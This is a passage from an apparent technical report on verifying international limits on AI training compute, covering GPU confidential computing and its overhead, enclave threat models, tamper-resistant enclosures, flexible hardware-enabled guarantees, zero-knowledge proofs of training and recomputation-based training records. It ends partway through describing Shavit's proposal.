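*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how Nvidia protects data moving between an enclave and a GPU. When the enclave starts, Nvidia's driver inside it and the firmware inside the GPU perform a *Diffie-Hellman exchange*, which lets two parties agree on a secret key that an eavesdropper on their line cannot work out. The GPU must then pass attestation before any program may run on it. The driver encrypts each batch of data and places it in a *bounce buffer*, a patch of ordinary memory that both the driver and the GPU can reach.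 The GPU copies the batch, decrypts it and stores it in its own protected memory. Results come back the same way, so an operator who looks in the buffer finds only encrypted data.

Encryption alone would not stop the operator from altering the data or resending old data. Each message therefore carries a tag, a short value computed from the key and the encrypted content, and the receiver rejects any message whose tag doesn't match. Both ends also count messages and use the count in the encryption. If the operator records message 500 and resends it later, the receiver's count will be higher and the check will fail. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 derives separate keys for different kinds of traffic from one shared secret.

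Newer processors and GPUs are due to encrypt the connection between them directly, without passing data through the buffer. That extra step accounts for part of the overhead of confidential computing today.

### What the protection costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* is the most detailed public measurement of how confidential computing affects performance. It comes from Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing, but its method is careful. The test machine had two Intel Xeon processors and eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Each workload ran twice on the same disks and GPUs, once with both Intel's and Nvidia's protections on and once with both off.

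| Workload | GPUs | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Answering users, with patched software | 1 | under 1% |
| Answering users, with unpatched software | 1 | 34–39% |
| Answering users, 229-billion-parameter model | 4 | about 1.5% |
| Same model | 8 | about 3% |
| Same model, short answers only | 8 | about 14% |
| Training models of 41 to 43 billion parameters | 8 | 10–13% |
| Training in a lower-precision (8-bit) format | 8 | 24% |

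The GPUs calculate as fast as before, and almost all of the cost comes from communication. Every time the processor hands the GPU a piece of work, the encrypted command takes about 12 microseconds longer. One common serving program did this about 185 times for each step of generating text:

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

Protection added a measured 2.28 milliseconds to a step that took 4.51 milliseconds without it. Bundling the commands avoids most of this delay, so the same hardware can lose either 1% or 39% of its performance, depending on the software. No such fix exists for the traffic between GPUs, which travels about 10% slower when the hardware encrypts it. This slows training more than answering questions because GPUs have to keep pooling their results during training.

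NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports similar figures for answering users. A 397-billion-parameter model on the company's B300 GPUs lost between 1.0% and 7.5% of its speed.

If the training figures held for the 33-day run at the limit in the earlier example, confidential computing would stretch it to 36 or 37 days, a delay a state could accept. But the figures come from a single machine, and a frontier run uses thousands. Confidential mode also blocks the fast route that GPUs in different machines normally use to exchange data, and nobody measured how much the slower route would slow training. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection across a whole rack for its newer Vera Rubin system, which would ease the problem within a rack but not between racks.

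### Whom the vendors had in mind

The benchmark "takes the guarantee as given and measures its price". Whether the guarantee holds depends on who is attacking. Engineers write a *threat model*, which lists the attacks a product should withstand and those it does not try to withstand.

Chip companies designed today's enclaves for cloud customers who worry about the cloud company's software, its administrators and other customers on the same machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur say Nvidia's system covers software attacks, replayed data, attempts to load old firmware and "basic" physical attacks, but not "sophisticated" physical attacks or denial of service, such as cutting the power.

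Asad and colleagues trust the cloud company to host the machines but not to operate the software. Trusting it as a host is reasonable when it has security guards, contracts and a reputation to lose. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), designers of these enclaves gave up resistance to physical attack in pursuit of very low overhead. This is partly why the figures in the table are low.

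Buyers can easily miss the distinction. The Blackwell benchmark opens by listing someone with physical access among the people who could read a customer's data, then states that confidential computing closes the gap. Two months earlier, the same company's description of its product explicitly required trust in the physical host.

In 2025, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek, university researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could obtain attestation keys and produce false reports that passed the checks, including checks on Nvidia GPUs. Intel said in a security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), that the work did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD announced the same day that it planned no fixes, for the same reason.

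The security expert Bruce Schneier rejected this reasoning in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The companies' technical documents do exclude these attacks, but Schneier's complaint fairly reflects what customers expect to be buying. The exclusion also does not always stop companies from issuing fixes. In December 2025, AMD released fixes for a separate problem that required physical access and lay outside its threat model, describing them as an extra layer of defence.

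### Why possession matters more with a state

Someone who rents a server has to worry about a dishonest technician, or a cloud company willing to ruin its own business by attacking its customers. Trask and colleagues' argument assumes that the cloud company and the chip maker won't conspire against the customer. Under a treaty, the host may be an adversarial state, so a verifier has to start with the attacks that vendors exclude from their threat models.

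Gu and colleagues point out that the most invasive attacks are difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That would deter a thief with one stolen server, but not a state with chips to spare.

A breach also harms a verifier differently from a tenant. Most tenants want privacy, and a breach exposes whatever data was on the machine at the time. A verifier mainly wants true statements, and someone with a stolen key can validly sign false ones for as long as others accept the key. The chip's maker can revoke the certificate, but only if it learns of the theft, and a state that stole the key would have no reason to report it. The first two premises of a compliance finding would then both fail with no visible sign.

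The risk of physical tampering falls mainly on the side that doesn't hold the machine. When the enclave is in the prover's building, the prover's weights are fairly safe because the verifier never touches the machine. But the secrecy of the verifier's questions and the integrity of the result depend entirely on how well the chip resists tampering by the prover. Moving the machine to the verifier's territory puts the prover's weights at risk instead. A prover that holds the machine can also unplug it, so a treaty would need a rule about tests that never finish.

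Better chips might close part of the gap, but the record so far is mixed. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 across its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technology. Security academics told them that hardware companies rarely hire the leading laboratories to attack their products. Sustained effort can improve security, as it has with phones. Hobbyists routinely broke the iPhone's secure boot in the early 2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones with software that is years out of date. Similar effort would do little for the AI chips already installed.

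### Enclosures and seals

Another answer is to protect the outside of the machine. A *tamper-evident* enclosure shows marks if someone has opened it, while a *tamper-responsive* one detects the attempt and reacts, for example by erasing its keys. Banks and governments have used tamper-responsive enclosures for decades to protect small cryptographic devices. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2022) describes an IBM card that monitors a protective mesh, its voltage and its temperature, and erases its secrets if it detects an anomaly.

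The US standard for such devices, FIPS 140, has four levels. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) counts only four products at the top level, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, although researchers broke an older IBM model. The same paper judges that states can probably defeat even the best enclosures now available, and that the cost to them of defeating each additional device is hard to estimate. This is an informed judgement based on public literature, since governments don't publish their successful attacks.

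AI chips are also much harder to enclose than a cryptographic card. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which must escape through the same boundary that keeps intruders out. A thin protective layer could sit between the chip and its cooler, or the enclosure could surround both and carry heat out through a sealed liquid loop. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists enclosures for AI hardware as a subject for future research. A start-up called TamperSec is working on them and, according to a notice by Jonathan H, was recruiting engineers to design and prototype the hardware.

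Researchers have built a prototype of a different protection, which fills a computer's case with radio signals and looks for changes in how they reflect. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that the prototype's detection has been tested on only one type of intrusion. A follow-up to the prototype work, *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), argues that the original proposal did not account for an attacker who deliberately tries to fool the sensing. It also describes radio coverage of the whole case as a problem to solve when fitting the system to existing computers.

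Seals and cameras are simpler, and nuclear inspectors already use both. Most data centres already have cameras. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates tamper-evident measures for chips as highly feasible within one to five years, but notes that they detect tampering and can't prevent it. Experts can apparently defeat some old seals, but it would be difficult to do this unnoticed on a large share of a data centre's chips.

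Inspections are more likely to catch a cheat who has to alter many machines. Suppose that tampering always leaves a mark and that inspectors open 300 of 100,000 chips, chosen at random. If the prover has altered 1% of the chips, the probability that inspectors miss all of them is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If it has altered only ten chips, that probability is about 97%. Seals and random inspection can give good protection against cheating that needs thousands of chips, such as a hidden training run. They give very little protection for a single evaluation on one machine, so the verifier would have to choose and guard that machine much more carefully.

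A state may want some of this protection for its own reasons. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which concerns protecting models from theft, calls for tamper protection on the chips that hold valuable weights. It notes that this protection has to extend beyond the part that stores the keys, because chips must decrypt data to compute on it. But a state that installs such enclosures to keep out foreign spies will also want to be able to open them, so a verifier would need to put its own seal on each enclosure.

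### Guarded and jointly run sites

An enclosure can be as large as a building. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a draft treaty that would gather nearly all AI chips, and every cluster above a small size, into monitored facilities. It cites the START I treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose verification included hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years. START I is strong evidence that rival powers can accept intrusive inspections, but weaker evidence that they would accept them at data centres, because a missile sits idle in its silo between inspections while a data centre is constantly running work its owner wants to hide.

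Guarding a small site would be much easier than guarding every cluster. An evaluation needs far fewer chips than a training run, so the two sides could keep a few machines for evaluations at a neutral site like the one Harack proposes, where neither side is alone with the hardware. The weaknesses of enclaves would matter less there, because anyone trying to break into one would have to do so in front of the other side's guards. The cloud industry is already moving a little in this direction. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes recent work that ties an enclave's attestation to evidence that the host is a particular registered machine in a secured data centre. Using this evidence, a verifier could refuse reports from any machine not listed for the guarded site.

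The prover would still have to bring genuine data to the site. To ensure this, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring a cluster's data cables rather than its chips. Taps on every data cable between the cluster and the outside world would hash all the traffic, committing the prover to what went in and out. An auditor would later pick some of the hashes, and the prover would have to send the matching data to a verification facility that checks it in private. A gateway on the cables would remove hidden signals that hashes can't catch, such as messages in the timing of the traffic.

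This design is appealing because it does not need a processor that both sides trust. Passive splitters copy the light in an optical fibre without processing it, and the two sides jointly generate any random numbers the system needs, so neither can control the outcome. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months with comparatively cheap parts. The system is still a design, and it covers only the tapped wires, so someone would still have to stop people from carrying disks out of the building.

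### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious proposal would build the verifier's requirements into the AI hardware. *Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEG, would pair each AI chip, or group of chips, with a *guarantee processor* that enforces agreed rules, and put both in a protective enclosure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes several uses, including tests in which neither side sees the other's secrets. With checks on training as well, the device could show that a developer ran certain automated tests on a model at regular intervals during training. Because the rules would be in software, the parties could make the hardware before settling every detail of a treaty.

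*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes one design in which the guarantee processor controls an *interlock*, a component on the only route by which data and instructions can reach the AI chip. The processor can therefore inspect everything that passes and encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure. The interlock treats the AI chip as a black box, so the verifier needs less information from the chip's maker and does not have to trust it as much. Before a large job, the guarantee processors would exchange encryption keys only with the other devices on a declared list. They could also be required to request approval from an outside body, which would give that body a record of every cluster that forms.

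An interlock close to the chip can monitor more of the chip's activity but has to keep up with much faster traffic. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its own memory, 900 gigabytes per second with neighbouring GPUs, and 128 gigabytes per second over the connection that leads to the wider network. Replacing the network card with an interlock would be easier and might work on existing machines. Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security boundary between virtual machines.

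An enclosure around a whole rack is quicker to design than one around each chip, but an intruder who gets through it can reach every chip inside. The security depends on never opening the enclosure for repairs, so designers could include spare chips and leave failed ones idle.

Deciding what the enclosure should do when it detects an intruder is a more political problem. Erasing secrets is enough to protect a model or a set of test questions, but stopping a state from using the chips without the guarantees would require the hardware to disable itself permanently. That amounts to a kill switch, which Chinese officials suspected the H20 contained. Baker and colleagues warn that built-in enforcement creates a risk of hostile use. One remedy they cite is to require several parties to approve any enforcement action.

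Parts of flexHEG exist, including the confidential evaluations, the security network cards and the top-rated enclosures for small devices. Combining them into a system that could withstand attack by a state still requires research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects the main difficulties to be designing and checking the secure processor and making the enclosure tamper-proof. Even a finished system would cover only machines equipped with it, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges, and a race could continue in secret at other data centres.

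## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Attestation and secure enclaves both require the verifier to trust a chip in the prover's building. A *zero-knowledge proof* would remove that requirement. It shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, and the verifier checks it on its own computer. Even an adversarial state that owns every machine involved and can take its chips apart can't produce a convincing proof of a false statement. In principle, this makes zero-knowledge proofs the best fit for a treaty between rivals, but they require far too much computation for large training runs, and cryptographers only know how to prove narrower statements than a treaty needs.

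### The statement

A *proof of training* is evidence that a model came from a stated training procedure on committed data. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) defines the zero-knowledge version as a proof that a party correctly trained a committed model on a committed dataset, without revealing anything else about the model or the dataset.

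The prover publishes commitments to the dataset, the starting weights and the final weights. Both sides also know the training algorithm, including the model's architecture and the number of steps, T. The prover then claims that there exist a dataset and a series of weights w(0), w(1), …, w(T) that match the commitments and satisfy, at every step t:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η × g(w(t), B(t))

Here B(t) is the *batch*, the small portion of the data that the model learns from at that step. The *gradient* g gives the direction in which changing the weights would increase the model's error fastest, and the *learning rate* η sets how far the weights move in the opposite direction. The statement must also specify how the prover picks each batch, usually through a random seed. Large developers use more complex update rules, but the form of the claim is the same.

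A verifier checking a compute limit can easily calculate the number of operations in a training run, because the public part of the statement fixes the model size, batch size and number of steps. Training a model that uses all its parameters on every input takes about six operations per parameter for each *token*, the unit of text that a model reads. With 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the run takes about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is under the 10^26 limit in the earlier example.

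In *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023), as in most such systems, the prover and verifier agree on the network's structure and training procedure beforehand. The zero-knowledge guarantee covers only the secret part of the statement, so it does not hide the architecture, which a developer may guard as closely as its weights.

### Completeness, soundness, zero knowledge

Three properties define these proofs. The first, *completeness*, means that an honest prover with a true statement always convinces the verifier, or has only a negligible chance of failing to, which protects a compliant state from a false accusation. The second, *soundness*, means, as before, that a false statement almost never passes.

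A proof is *zero knowledge* if there is a *simulator*, an efficient program that doesn't know the secret but can still write transcripts that no efficient test can tell from real ones. Since the verifier could have written such a transcript itself, it can't learn anything about the weights from a real one. A prover can't use the simulator to cheat, because the simulator chooses the verifier's random questions before it writes the answers, while a real prover has to answer questions it could not predict.

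Practical systems have slightly weaker soundness than proofs in the strict sense. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such proofs, which are sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, from *arguments*, which are sound only against a prover who can't solve certain hard mathematical problems. *zkLoRA* and most other systems for machine learning are arguments. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts the chance of accepting a false claim at about 2^−127. Nearly all of that is the assumed chance that a prover solves the underlying hard problems, and luck in the random checks contributes less than 2^−209.

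### Turning one update into arithmetic

The proofs work in a *finite field*, the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, where sums and products wrap around on reaching p, like hours on a clock. In these systems, p is about 2^255. Field arithmetic is exact, and it lets the verifier detect cheating because two different polynomials of low degree have the same value at very few points. If the verifier compares them at one random point, it will almost certainly notice that they differ.

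To prove one training update, the prover goes through these steps:

1. It turns every number into an integer by multiplying by a fixed scale and rounding. Sun and colleagues use a scale of 2^16, so a weight of 0.0123 becomes 806.
2. It writes the update as a sequence of operations: the forward pass, which computes the model's predictions and their error, the backward pass, which computes the gradient, and the change to the weights. Most of the work is matrix multiplication.
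3. It commits to the matrices.
4. It proves each operation by answering random challenges.
5. It proves that each operation's output is the next one's input, so that it can't slip in different numbers between them.

### A two-by-two multiplication

A verifier can check a matrix multiplication without repeating it. For example, let X have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let W have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product Y has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), and computing it the ordinary way takes eight multiplications.

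Once the prover has committed to all three matrices, the verifier picks two random numbers, say r = 3 and c = 2. It blends the rows with weights 1 − r = −2 and r = 3, and the columns with weights 1 − c = −1 and c = 2:

Blended row of X: −2 × (1, 2) + 3 × (3, 4) = (7, 8)

Blended column of W: −1 × (5, 7) + 2 × (6, 8) = (7, 9)

Blended entry of Y: (2 × 19) − (4 × 22) − (3 × 43) + (6 × 50) = 121

If Y is correct, the blended row times the blended column must equal the blended entry. Here both are 121, since 7 × 7 + 8 × 9 = 121. If the prover had put 51 in place of 50, the blended entry would be 127 and the check would fail. A wrong Y would pass only if its errors cancelled under weights that the prover didn't know when it committed. In a field of only 97 numbers, the chance of that would be at most 2 in 97. In a field whose size is a prime near 2^255, it is less than one in 10^76.

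At this size the check takes more work than the multiplication, but for 1,000 × 1,000 matrices the multiplication takes a billion steps and the blending only about three million.

The verifier still needs all three matrices for this, and the prover wants to hide them. So the prover does the blending and uses a *sumcheck*, a protocol for proving a long sum, to show that 7 × 7 + 8 × 9 really is 121. It treats the row (7, 8) as the line 7 + t, which equals 7 when t = 0 and 8 when t = 1, and the column (7, 9) as the line 7 + 2t. Then it sends their product:

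g(t) = (7 + t)(7 + 2t) = 49 + 21t + 2t²

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 49 + 72 = 121. It then picks a random t, say 5, and computes g(5) = 204. If g is correct, the values of the two lines at t = 5 must multiply to 204, and they do: 12 × 17 = 204. Here 12 is a single blended entry of X, and 17 is a single blended entry of W. Some commitment schemes let the prover open one such entry with a short proof.

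The claim about the whole product is now a claim about one number from each matrix. With rows of 1,024 numbers, the sumcheck takes ten rounds, each halving the number of terms in the sum. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) explains that the protocol isn't private by itself, because values such as 12 and 17 leak a little about the weights. Real systems keep these values inside commitments and mask the polynomials with random ones.

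In the example, the verifier asks questions live. Liao and colleagues instead derive each challenge from a hash of everything the prover has produced so far, so the prover can't control it. This produces a file that any number of states can check at any time without further help from the prover.

With these techniques, checking takes little compute, but the prover still has to do the original multiplication and much more computation besides. It has to commit to the numbers involved, which takes long calculations on integers hundreds of bits wide, whereas a GPU does a 16-bit multiplication in a single hardware operation. The commitments also need public parameters with no hidden relation between them. A prover that chose the parameters could build in such a relation and later open a commitment to different weights, so the parties need to generate them in a way that neither side controls.

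### Why rounding and non-linear functions cost extra

Addition and multiplication fit a finite field naturally, but training also needs other operations, such as rounding. Multiplying two numbers at scale 2^16 gives a number at scale 2^32, which the prover has to bring back to 2^16 by dividing and dropping the remainder. This division can't be written directly as additions and multiplications, so the prover supplies the rounded result and the remainder, and shows that together they give back the original product. It also has to prove that the remainder is smaller than 2^16, because in modular arithmetic it could otherwise find a remainder that makes any false result add up.

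Neural networks also contain simple non-linear functions. A common one is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A field has no negative numbers, because −5 is the same element as p − 5. Sun and colleagues therefore have the prover supply two extra values for each input, its absolute value and a sign bit. For an input of −5, these are 5 and 0. The verifier checks that 5 × (2 × 0 − 1) equals the input, −5, and that 5 × 0 equals the output, 0. The backward pass uses the same bit. As with rounding, the prover must show that the extra values are in the permitted range.

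Language models use harder functions, such as *softmax*, which turns scores into probabilities using exponentials. For these, the prover proves that each of its secret input-output pairs appears in a public table. Liao and colleagues split each exponential into five pieces, each with its own table of 65,536 rows. The verifier has to build the tables itself because, as Liang and colleagues point out, a prover who could choose the table could also choose the function.

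Matrix multiplication takes up most of the computation in ordinary training, but because of these extras, softmax took 56–64% of the proving time in Liang and colleagues' benchmarks. Matrix multiplications outside the attention part of the model took only 4 to 6 seconds out of 41 to 59.

A deeper problem is that the proof and the hardware use different arithmetic. GPUs train in *floating point*, which keeps a limited number of digits and lets the decimal point move, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) object that existing systems therefore prove a computation that the GPUs didn't perform. They consider that acceptable for a single answer from a model, but not for training. The objection is a good one, because each update starts from the weights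 the previous one produced. Small differences carry forward, and a run repeated in fixed-point arithmetic would generally end with different weights. The prover would have to train in fixed-point arithmetic from the start.

*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol in which the prover and verifier both calculate approximately, and the prover shows that its output is close to the exact one. Any tolerance in the checks lets a dishonest prover introduce some error at every step. The protocol therefore sets the tolerances by working backwards from the final check, so that a large error in the output can't shrink until the checks miss it. The paper's results are theorems about arithmetic circuits, still some way from software that could prove a training run.

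### Chaining the updates

A training run has thousands or millions of updates. If the prover sent a separate proof for each, the verifier's work would grow with the length of the run. Kaizen, a system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, avoids this through *recursion*. The proof for update 500 shows that update 500 is correct and that the proof for update 499 passes its check. The proof for update 499 does the same for update 498, and so on back to the start. This is possible because checking a proof is itself a computation, so the prover can prove that the check would succeed. The verifier therefore checks only the latest proof.

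The prover doesn't have to fix the number of updates in advance, and it has an up-to-date proof after each one. At any point during a run, a state could therefore give the treaty body a proof of how much computing the model had used so far.

The same kinds of matrix multiplication recur in every layer and every update, so Sun and colleagues' prover stacks them and proves them together. This saves the prover a great deal of time, but the total checking time still grows with the length of the training run.

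### What the systems have achieved

Early practical proofs of training covered only logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Liang and colleagues list one with about a thousand parameters. The table lists later systems. Where a system reports commitment time separately, the table gives both times under prover time.

| System | What it proves | Model size (parameters) | Prover time | Proof size | Checking time |
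|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL (2023) | Training updates, in stacks of 1,024 | 10 million | 0.86 s per update | About 9 kB per update | 0.19 s per update |
| Kaizen (2024) | All updates so far | 10 million | 22 min per update | 1.36 MB in total | 0.1 s in total |
| ZkAudit (2024) | One training update | 3.5 million | 328 s | 9 kB | 0.006 s |
| zkLoRA (2025) | One fine-tuning update on one example | 13 billion | 249 s, plus 554 s for commitments | 233 MB of commitments | 3.7 s |
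| zkLLMPoT (2026) | One test of a finished model | 13 billion | 131 s, plus about half an hour for a reusable commitment | 17–20 MiB for models a tenth of the size | Under 0.5 s |

zkDL can prove each update of a 10-million-parameter network in less than a second, but only when it stacks at least 16 updates. Proving a single update took about 6 seconds with stacking across layers, and 45 to 49 seconds with no stacking. Checking the proofs was also slow by the standards of the field, because the verifier's part of the protocol runs mostly in sequence and can't make full use of a GPU. At 0.19 seconds per update, checking a run of a million updates would take about 53 hours, even for this small network.

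Kaizen makes the opposite trade-off. Checking takes a tenth of a second regardless of the length of the run, but the prover needs 22 minutes for each update with a batch of 16 images, which is still 43 times faster than a general-purpose recursive proof. One pass through CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images, takes 3,125 such updates. Proving them one after another would take about 48 days, and training normally needs many passes. Liang and colleagues quote somewhat lower times from the conference version, 882 seconds for proving and 218 for commitments, but one pass would still take more than a month.

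The jump to 13 billion parameters in 2025 came from proving less of the computation. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, is a fine-tuning method that freezes a finished model's weights and trains two small matrices for certain layers. Liao and colleagues prove the forward pass, the backward pass and the update only for those matrices. They measured a single update on a single example, which took about 13 minutes for the largest model. A proof of this kind takes the frozen weights as given, so it can't show how they were trained. That earlier training accounts for nearly all the compute that a limit on training compute would need to count.

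### zkLLMPoT and the proof of a test

Despite its name, Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT proves that a reported test score is genuine, not that any training happened. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) separates such proofs from proofs that a model came from a declared procedure. Liang and colleagues say this themselves, arguing that proving every backward pass of a large language model is impractical with current techniques.

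Their procedure fixes the order of events so that the developer can't train for the test:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as the model's error in predicting the next word, and the range of scores that counts as a pass.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test texts and send them.
4. The developer runs the model on them and proves that the committed weights produce the score it reports.

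The prover's work doesn't depend on how long training took, which is why the proving times compare so well with Kaizen's. For models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, proving took an estimated 41 to 59 seconds on a 512-token text. Each figure is a careful estimate of the time for a complete proof, made by adding separate benchmarks for each kind of operation, run on made-up numbers of the right size. Sharing the GPU with other users slowed the work by up to 70 times.

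A zero-knowledge proof of a model's test score can help verify a treaty claim that the model passed an evaluation before use. Like an enclave, it keeps the model secret, and it doesn't require trust in a chip. Unlike an enclave, it doesn't hide the test, because the test texts are a public input that the developer sees. A verifier would therefore need fresh questions for every audit and couldn't use the dangerous questions in some biological tests. A good score is strong evidence that the committed model has an ability, but a bad score is weaker evidence that the developer lacks a model with that ability, since it may have committed to a worse model than the one it uses.

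### How far this is from a frontier run

Every proof of full training in the table covers a network with about 10 million parameters or fewer. Llama 3.1, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give as an example of a recent large model, has 405 billion, about 40,000 times as many. Some other designs have nearly a trillion parameters but use only a fraction of them at a time.

The gap in time is just as large. An update of zkDL's network takes about 3.8 × 10^9 operations, which the experiment's GPU could do in roughly half a millisecond at 35% of its rated 32-bit speed. Proving the update took 0.86 seconds, more than a thousand times as long. An ordinary update of Kaizen's network should take a few milliseconds on a GPU, so its 22-minute proof is slower by a factor in the hundreds of thousands. Similarly, Baker and colleagues, cited by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, estimate the overhead of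 zero-knowledge proofs for training at around 500,000 times.

In the earlier example, 100,000 chips reach the limit of 10^26 operations in 33 days. At 500,000 times the work, the same chips would need about 45,000 years to prove the run. At zkDL's much lower ratio, they would need more than a century. Longer runs offer no savings under this approach because, as Tan, Gascón and colleagues observe, proving the whole process inherently takes work proportional to the number of updates.

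Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think the obstacle is today's method rather than zero-knowledge proofs themselves. They propose proving random samples of the GPUs' actual floating-point operations, checked against commitments made during training, and estimate that this would slow training by less than 10%. Nobody has built it, and they list 13 open problems. The riskiest is a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a model with at least a million parameters. They say nobody has demonstrated one, which can be true only for floating-point arithmetic, because zkDL and Kaizen both did it in fixed point with ten million. The design also needs an independent way to observe the traffic between the cluster's machines. Ideally this would be a device that the auditor installs on the cables, so a scheme meant to avoid trusting hardware would depend on a device in the prover's data centre.

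Re-running parts of the training takes much less compute than proving it in zero knowledge. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) found it about 220 times more efficient than Kaizen on a similar update. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) call zero-knowledge methods "usually too slow to be practical". Their own method, which uses occasional replays, slowed training by a factor of at most 1.19.

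### What a valid proof leaves open

Even if proofs of training took no computation to produce, and a state supplied a flawless one showing that its largest model took 6 × 10^25 operations, the verifier would learn nothing about any other run. The proof shows only that a suitable series of updates exists, and no number of such proofs can show that there were no other runs. Baker and colleagues therefore treat checking declared work and ruling out undeclared compute as separate tasks, each with its own methods.

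A state can also hide earlier training in the starting weights. If it splits a run into two stages, as in the earlier example, and keeps the first secret, it can commit to the resulting weights as its starting point and still produce a valid proof for the second stage. The verifier can guard against this by requiring the proof to show that the starting weights were generated from an agreed random seed. This doesn't work for fine-tuning, which starts from a trained model, so the verifier needs a proof of that model's training too.

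A commitment to the data fixes its bytes but doesn't show what they represent. A file that the prover describes as public web text could hold military records, biological sequences, or the written output of a larger, unreported model. Training on such output is a common way to pass abilities from one model to another, and the proof's operation count would include learning from the text but not producing it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a partial remedy called ZkAudit. The developer proves that its committed weights came from its committed data, and auditors can then request the result of any function on either, with a proof that the result is right. For example, an auditor could count how many records a published classifier flags as biological. But auditors can only ask about properties that they can express as a program, and a prover who knows the classifier can prepare the data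 to get past it.

Finally, neither a proof of training nor an enclave test can show which model the state goes on to use. *Proofs of inference* partly address this by showing that a particular answer came from the committed weights. The fastest such system that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found takes up to 15 minutes for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, so a verifier could check a few answers but not all of them. Rounding complicates these checks, because the provable copy of a model holds integers while the copy in service usually holds floating-point numbers. The two copies have different hashes, so the verifier needs further evidence that they are the same model. Outsiders also have no answers to check if a state keeps a model for its own use.

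## Training records checked by re-running samples

A verifier that can't wait for a zero-knowledge proof of a whole training run can instead check parts of the run by *recomputation*. The prover keeps a detailed record during training and commits to it. The verifier then picks a few stretches of the run, and other machines recompute them. If the results match the record, the verifier has evidence that the rest of the record is accurate too. Recomputation needs little cryptography beyond hashes and signatures, but the verifier has to trust the machines that do it, and someone has to own those machines.

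### What the record contains

A training record holds the settings (including the code and random seeds), the data in the order they were used, and *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model saved at intervals. The stretch of training between one checkpoint and the next is a *segment*. Besides the weights, *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) stores in each checkpoint the training algorithm's running averages of past gradients, the state of the random number generator, and the position in the dataset. If any of these is missing, even an honest re-run can diverge from the original run.

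The prover commits to the whole record by publishing the root of a *hash tree*. To build the tree, it hashes each piece of the record, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until one hash, the root, remains. The prover can later show that any single piece belongs to the record by revealing it along with the few hashes that connect it to the root. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed signing such a root so that a verifier could check all or part of a training run. The paper assumed that repeating the same training gives the same result, which is often untrue on GPUs.

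### Proof-of-Learning

The best-known early scheme was designed for disputes between companies, rather than states, over who trained a model. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed that the developer save checkpoints and the order of the data batches, and that the verifier re-run updates of its choosing, giving priority to those that changed the weights most. They claimed that faking such a record takes at least as much computing as training the model, and supported this with a mathematical analysis of how hard it is to run training backwards. Their experiments showed that the check tolerates ordinary differences in hardware and software.

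Other researchers soon showed that the scheme could accept false records from someone who held the finished model and the training data. Later schemes restrict the prover's choice of starting weights and data order, run a test that takes little compute on every segment before re-running a few, or remove the numerical differences that a forger could exploit.

A treaty needs a stronger guarantee than the one Jia and colleagues sought. They worried about a forger who wants to avoid the expense of training, but a state that has broken a limit has already paid for the real run and might pay for a second one to hide it. The state also knows everything about the run it is hiding.

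### Shavit's proposal

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model, adapted the idea of re-running samples for use in enforcing rules on large training runs. It proposes linking the training record to the chips so that a prover can't present a clean record of a different run.

1. At random moments, firmware on each AI chip briefly pauses it, hashes the part of the model's weights in its memory, and stores the hash.
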